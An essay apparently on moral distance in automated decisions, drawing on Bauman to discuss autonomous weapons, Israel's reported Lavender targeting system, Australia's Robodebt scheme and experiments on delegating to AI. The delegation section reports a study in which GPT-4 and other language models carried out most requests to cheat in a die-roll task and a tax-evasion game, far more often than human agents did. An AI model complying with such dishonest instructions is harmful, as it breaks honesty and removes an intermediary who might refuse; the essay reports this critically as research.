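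Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz make the fullest version of the argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), drawing on Kelman and Arendt rather than Bauman. Defenders of autonomous weapons say that machines will not commit atrocities out of fear or hatred. Renic and Schwarz reply that much of the worst violence in history was dispassionate. They accept some system in war, since the laws of war are themselves a system, but object to what they call intensified systematization, in which calculation, classification and the efficient elimination of targets come before everything else.

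They argue first that this degrades the people it targets. During the Boer War, British commanders measured their sweeps of the countryside by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The SS sorted camp prisoners by coloured triangles. In Vietnam the US military judged progress by the number of enemy dead, and its soldiers could treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy. An AI system takes such sorting further. It receives an image as an array of numbers, compares it with patterns learned from labelled examples, and assigns it a category and a confidence percentage. It may mark a person based on correlations that have little to do with what he has done or intends to do.

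Renic and Schwarz locate the offence to human dignity in this process rather than in the explosion, since a missile does the same thing to a body whoever or whatever aims it. But long-range weapons seem to raise the same worry, because a gun crew that fires at a map reference doesn't consider the worth of the people there either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a wrong peculiar to autonomous weapons. They suggest that soldiers are bound by a "martial contract", under which they give up their right not to be killed only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. A commander who sends a machine breaks the contract. If they are right, the wrong doesn't depend on distance, because a commander would commit it by sending a machine to kill at arm's length but not by ordering a gun crew to fire from ten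 miles away. The contract covers only combatants, so it cannot explain what is wrong with killing a civilian whom the system has mistaken for one.

Renic and Schwarz then consider how autonomous weapons might create each of Kelman's conditions for the people who do the killing. Authorization comes from the computer. Operators rarely understand how it reached its result and may have only seconds to respond, so they tend to accept the result without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Routinization narrows each person's attention to a single task, while other people design the system, program it and set its parameters. It also removes the moments of doubt in which somebody might ask whether an attack is right. Dehumanization affects the operators as well as the targets, because the work separates the operators' thinking from their feelings and leaves them little to decide.

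Routinization carries over well, since dividing up the work has the same effect whether a clerk or a computer does the last step. Authorization fits less well, because Kelman had in mind a superior with the right to give orders. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the machine doesn't have this formal kind of authority, but the difference matters more than they allow. An operator with automation bias defers because he thinks the computer is probably right, not out of duty. Better information about its errors might change his mind, but it would not release a soldier from an order.

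Their evidence comes mainly from history, since they had no studies of people using autonomous weapons in battle. They say that violence by autonomous weapons is not morally close to the mass killings of the twentieth century, even if some of the processes are alike. Güneysu relies on their article but drops this qualification, and describes killing by such weapons as no different from the mass murders of the Nazi bureaucracy. That cannot be right as a general claim, because the Nazi bureaucracy was trying to destroy a people, while an army can also use an autonomous weapon against an enemy tank column.

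### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Lavender used information such as contacts and movements to score how likely almost every resident was to be a militant, and it marked about 37,000 people. People approved the targets and pilots dropped the bombs, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but it matters to the argument because it shows how little human approval may involve.

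According to Abraham's sources, officers checked a sample of Lavender's choices and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the error rate held across the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked some 3,700 people. Two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, which summarized the investigation, noted that the army bombed many suspects at home with their families, often with unguided bombs.

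The army denied much of this. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

One officer told Abraham that everyone there had lost people on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. Few participants could be expected to state the critics' case more directly. But he was describing how the work felt, and his account doesn't establish that he would otherwise have refused to do it.

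Policy explains more of the deaths than distance does. Commanders decided how many civilians they were willing to kill, so an analyst who spent an hour on each name and got every one right could still have sent a bomb to a house with fifteen civilians in it. In *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman pointed to reports that the army had also loosened its rules for bombing non-military targets. She regards the promised precision of AI as a pretext for speeding up the killing. Downey similarly argues in *The alibi of AI* (2025) that the technology helps to excuse political choices about war.

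In a 2026 article in *Big Data & Society*, the sociologist Ori Schwarz asked why the Israeli army would need technology to tell targets apart when it seemed to be destroying whole neighbourhoods. He interviewed Israeli reserve officers and concluded that AI made the destruction possible within the army's own rules. The army had relaxed its reading of the laws of war but not abandoned them. Lawyers took part in approving targets, and each air strike needed a military justification. In earlier wars the air force had run out of approved targets. A former chief of staff said that in 2021 AI had produced 100 targets a day, compared with 50 a year by hand.

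AI could therefore provide a separate reason for each of thousands of strikes, even though together they levelled entire districts. One officer described finding a missile under a residential building as "moral cover" for killing the hundreds of people who lived there. Another had tested the system against human analysts and found that it made fewer mistakes. Ori Schwarz accepts that this may be true of each strike, but points out that producing targets faster led to many more strikes, and so to more civilian deaths overall. On his account, even an error-free system could have had the same result.

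This supports Bauman's argument but also complicates it. The officers judged their work by procedure. They stressed that a target required two independent sources, that a lawyer sat in the room and that the air force documented every bomb. Yet people don't need to justify an action they regard as morally neutral, and the officers had to justify thousands of strikes. They asked whether each attack was permissible, but nobody had to ask whether it was permissible to destroy a town. One officer raised that question only afterwards, remarking that with Beit Hanoun a pile of dust, it hardly mattered whether there had been targets under all the houses.

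Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gave a common warning about military AI, that protection for civilians will decline as states replace legal assessment with probabilities. Ori Schwarz's account complicates this warning by describing how protection collapsed even though legal assessment continued.

His interviews also fit poorly with the idea of automation bias. Many analysts distrusted the scores and abandoned systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow. They wanted a story about each target that they could defend to a superior. Developers won them over by playing down the AI and showing that a respected former intelligence officer, called Sharon in the article, had already looked at the target. The army also rejected a proposal to send the highest-scoring targets straight to the aircraft, partly so that someone would be responsible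 for mistakes. This caution is hard to reconcile with approvals that took 20 seconds. Practice may have varied between units, and officers who speak to a researcher have an interest in describing their work as careful.

### Whether cold machines would be more humane

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers. He lists revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and the pleasure of killing among the causes of war crimes, and he thinks machines could help with some of them. The lawyer Marco Sassòli adds that a robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until it has established that the target is legitimate. Human judgement is also a low standard to meet. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a study which found that people misidentifying targets caused close to half of the civilian casualties for which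 US forces were responsible in Afghanistan.

Arkin's argument has some force against Bauman in particular, because Bauman underrated cruelty at close quarters. A machine would not have eaten and laughed at the edge of the pit at Lutsk, but it would still have shot everyone who fitted the category it had been given. Renic and Schwarz make this reply, arguing that autonomous weapons may reduce crimes of passion while making systematic crimes easier to commit. Gaza gives their view some support. The officer who trusted the machine more than a grieving soldier was making Arkin's argument, but commanders had raised the number of civilian deaths they would permit after an attack that left Israel shocked and angry, and a machine's lack of emotion could not change that decision.

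Erich Riesen's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues more modestly that states shouldn't ban such weapons, without claiming that they should use them all things considered. One of Riesen's reasons is that the weapons would spare soldiers the psychological and moral harm of killing. The critics largely agree that the weapons would relieve people of this burden, but they fear what people will do without it.

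That relief is dangerous only if the burden restrains someone. Drone crews were often disturbed by what they saw but kept flying missions, so sparing them the distress might not have led to many more strikes. The relief may matter more for the people who give the orders. Renic and Schwarz note that dehumanization in the American drone programme occurred mainly at the level of policy, not among the crews. They also quote Barack Obama, who said in 2020 that the machinery of the programme had started "becoming too easy" and that he had to remind everyone involved that it wasn't target practice.

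## How the argument was applied to automated decisions, 2016–2026

The case against drones rested partly on the idea that killing is easier for someone who doesn't have to face the victim. Carolina Villegas-Galaviz and Kirsten Martin applied the same idea to civilian decisions in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023). They suggested that a bank may find it easier to refuse a mortgage, or a company to dismiss a worker, if software makes the decision and nobody has to see the person affected.

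"Moral Distance, AI, and the Ethics of Care" distinguishes two kinds of moral distance. Proximity distance separates people in space, time or culture. Bureaucratic distance arises from hierarchy, from long processes in which each person handles a small part, and from "principlism", which means blindly following rules whatever a person's circumstances. The paper takes much of this from Bauman's 1989 book and argues that AI increases all of these distances.

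Their best example is Amazon, which used software to rate its delivery drivers and dismissed some of them by automated email. A manager who had once been a driver might have understood that a low score reflected a bad route, and would have had to speak to the driver before dismissing him. The software let Amazon dismiss drivers without that understanding or conversation. It dismissed an army veteran who said he had done nothing wrong, and a mother it had earlier told, through its app, that she was doing a "great" job.

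Some of their other examples have little to do with moral restraint. They illustrate distance in time with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began using offensive language within hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. Its makers failed to predict what users would teach it, but distance from future consequences didn't make anyone behave worse. Their example of cultural distance is admissions software that misreads Spanish grades because only about one student in twenty in Spain gets the top mark. An admissions officer who knew nothing about Spain would make the same mistake, though software would repeat it for every Spanish applicant. The feature of principlism they object to also has a benefit, since a rule that ignores people's circumstances also ignores their personal connections, and they accept that distance can make decisions more impartial.

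Their remedy is the ethics of care, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the 1980s. It starts from the needs and relationships of particular people rather than from impartial principles. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin want developers and companies to consider who depends on the person affected by a decision, that person's circumstances and vulnerability, and whether anyone has listened to them. A student's low grades may reflect time spent looking after a sick parent, for example, and a driver should be able to contest a dismissal before it takes effect. Listening is the easiest of these to put into practice. To consider the rest, an organisation would have to collect far more information about people's families and illnesses, building a more intrusive data double.

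Few writers have applied Bauman's term "adiaphorization" to algorithms or welfare offices. Kadiroğlu and Akan apply it to Jonathan Glazer's film *The Zone of Interest*. Writers on automated welfare have mostly used related ideas. Real Life's *Rule by Nobody* argues that algorithms update bureaucracy's old strategy for evasion. Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* examines Robodebt, an Australian debt scheme, using Guy Adams and Danny Balfour's concept of "administrative evil", in which officials do harm under cover of routine work. *Bureaucratic bastardry* (2022) examines the same scheme through "bureaucratic animosity", a term that suggests hostility towards the people affected and not just indifference.

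### How Robodebt worked

Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme, demanding repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The Department of Social Services advised on policy and law. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a Royal Commission into the scheme, and the Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted the overview of her findings.

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but employers reported wages to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefit and truthfully declared no income. The software would spread her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, treat her as having earned $500 in each fortnight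 on benefit, and could calculate a debt from the difference. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

For years, Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, read the files, contacted the people involved and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payments. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work themselves. They could be asked for evidence from as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't respond or couldn't produce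 the evidence, the system used the average and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

The projected savings depended on keeping people away from staff. Drawing on "behavioural insights", the planners deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and the debt notices didn't explain how the debts had been calculated. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases it had previously reviewed in a year. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the pilots, so the planners had good reason to expect many automatic debts. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

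*Accountability and justice* called for a Royal Commission and estimated that the department had raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### What officials and ministers knew

Lawyers at Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser added that it could produce wrong debts. In February 2015 a briefing told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. Within weeks they drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

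Until late 2016, the planners could avoid seeing what the scheme would do to people. They had not consulted welfare organisations or tested the online screens on recipients. Holmes thought they either didn't realise that many recipients couldn't manage an online system or were callously indifferent to it. Bauman's account of hidden harm fits this period well, because the planners worked with discrepancies, reviews and projected savings, much as the railway managers he describes worked with weight and distance.

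It fits much less well after December 2016, when newspapers and social media carried many stories of false debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister for human services explaining why averaging gave wrong results. The people in charge could no longer miss the harm because of their distance from it, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. When a tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases, the department corrected those debts and kept averaging in others. In 2018 a law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but Social Services did not have the advice finalised or act on it. Ministers defended the scheme in public. One of them, Stuart Robert, cited statistics about the accuracy of the debts that he "knew could not be right", according to the commission's findings as reported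 by the Goulburn Post.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had looked into the scheme in 2017. He concluded that it calculated debts accurately from the information available and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then used his report to answer their critics. The question had changed from whether it was right to treat people this way to whether the software followed its rules, which is close to what Bauman meant by adiaphorization.

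Bauman's account of discipline explains another part of what happened in Robodebt. Holmes was dismayed by how far public servants went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. But Weber's conscientious official also obeys the law, so an official who cared only about correct procedure should have stopped Robodebt before it began. Holmes also blamed politicians on both sides for presenting welfare recipients as a burden on taxpayers, although the evidence showed very little fraud. Morrison had said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Such language can push people towards the edge of the universe of obligation even when no computer is involved.

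The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom Holmes had referred to the commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. Both deceptions concerned how the scheme worked and whether it was lawful. People don't usually hide something they regard as neutral, but an official can worry about a legal problem without thinking much about the people who receive the letters. The commission criticised Wilson for her "uninterest in and lack of concern" over the problems that had led the Ombudsman to investigate.

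The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. Holmes had found some of Morrison's evidence untrue, and The New Daily (2023) reported that he rejected all her findings against him. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on his officials, and thought a minister could not be expected to re-examine the legal basis of each of the 51 proposals in the submission to Cabinet. Wilson had relied in 2015 on assurances from Human Services. This comes close to free-floating responsibility. Power to Persuade's essay describes the split between the departments as a source of "strategic ignorance", but the finding against Withnell suggests that some of the ignorance came from a lie, which Bauman's account of the division of labour does little to explain.

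The legal scholar Elise Bant argues that asking what each individual knew can distract from the organisation's fault. She proposes judging an organisation's intentions by its systems, and on that basis sees a culpable mindset that goes well beyond the ignorance and incompetence ministers and officials claimed. This could be a better way to hold a government responsible, but it can't show whether the people inside it had stopped seeing a moral question.

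Robodebt is also weak evidence about AI itself. Anton van den Hengel, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021), blamed the policy and said the technology had done effectively what it was asked to do. Clerks applying the same rule would have produced the same false debts, but far more slowly, and a clerk who read the file might have noticed that somebody had lost her job. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission's conclusion that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm".

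The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including more face-to-face help, more social workers and a period of front-line work for senior staff. These are practical versions of what Villegas-Galaviz and Martin want from an ethics of care. The commission also proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Terry Carney, a law professor whose criticism of averaging had helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, concluded in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the later reforms protect individuals' rights better but do little about the structural reasons for such schemes.

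### Experiments on delegating to AI

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people behave worse when a machine stands between them and the result, which Robodebt can't show. They published their 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises them in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more money for reporting a higher number. Some made the report themselves, while others delegated it to a machine, and the researchers varied how participants could instruct the machine.

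| How the participant made the report | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the roll in person | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose training data from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player | about half |
| Set a seven-point scale between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Writing rules required participants to specify that a one should be reported as a six, while moving a scale towards profit let them avoid stating the lie.

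This is good evidence about delegation but weaker evidence about AI. The 95 per cent baseline comes from people who had no intermediary. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model, and the researchers found only some evidence that participants intended more dishonesty when they used the AI. People might be just as tempted to act dishonestly when they can give vague instructions to a human assistant.

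Human and machine agents differed more clearly. Human agents could earn a bonus for acting as the instructions intended, yet they complied with only 42 per cent of requests to cheat fully in the die-roll task, against 93 per cent for GPT-4. In a game about evading tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to include one. Developers have since released much newer models, so the percentages may no longer hold. Still, the comparison gives a measure of what critics of autonomous weapons feared, that replacing people with machines removes intermediaries who might refuse.

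The die-roll task has no visible victim and the stakes are small, though the researchers point out that behaviour in it reflects dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as fare dodging. Pity may restrain people from taking away somebody's income even if they would happily lie about a die. Milgram's participants, by contrast, believed that someone was in pain. The cheats were also acting for their own gain, whereas the officials who ran Robodebt did not keep the repayments. A count of false reports also cannot show whether the cheats felt less responsible or felt just as responsible and cheated anyway. To tell Bauman's two mechanisms apart, an experiment would need to measure how responsible participants felt and give the machine's action an identifiable victim.

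### Records and blame

Supporters of automation reply that human officials are not especially open or fair. Virginia Eubanks met this argument while researching her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which includes a study of software that scores reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes her account of administrators who told her that the new tools increase transparency, since nobody can see inside a caseworker's head. Eubanks found this view of people deeply troubling, but she accepted that caseworkers' discretion accounts for some of the racial disparity in child welfare. In another passage, quoted in *How machine learning veils human bias* (Carrigan, 2019), she replied that the model also has human bias built into it. She contrasted the county's screeners, who come from varied backgrounds,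 with the model, which applies "the discretion of the few".

Robodebt partly supports the administrators. Because the department had used one faulty method throughout, the government could identify the debts that depended on it and refund them. If thousands of officers had made as many mistakes, each for their own reasons, correcting them would have been much harder. But Holmes couldn't tell from the calculations who was to blame. She had to establish that from briefings, legal advice and the evidence of 115 witnesses, after the government had produced more than 958,000 documents. The people with the debts couldn't find out how the department had calculated them, so even a perfect record would not have helped them. Her commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules.

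Even with good records, people may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Bauman worried that nobody would be responsible, whereas Elish described people who are held too responsible given how little control they had. Both can happen in the same case, because blaming the operator frees everyone else from responsibility.

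The inquiries into Robodebt avoided this by concentrating on ministers and senior officials rather than the temporary staff who answered the phones. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This common remedy could reintroduce the problem, because an officer who had to approve 20,000 letters a week could check hardly any of them and would be the obvious person to blame for the false ones.

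That officer would need time to check each case and the authority to change the result. The New Daily (2026) published an opinion piece about a newer Australian assessment system in which even a reviewer at the appeals tribunal can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. The reviewer is in much the same position as the junior call-centre employees Bauman described, who listen to complaints they have no power to resolve.
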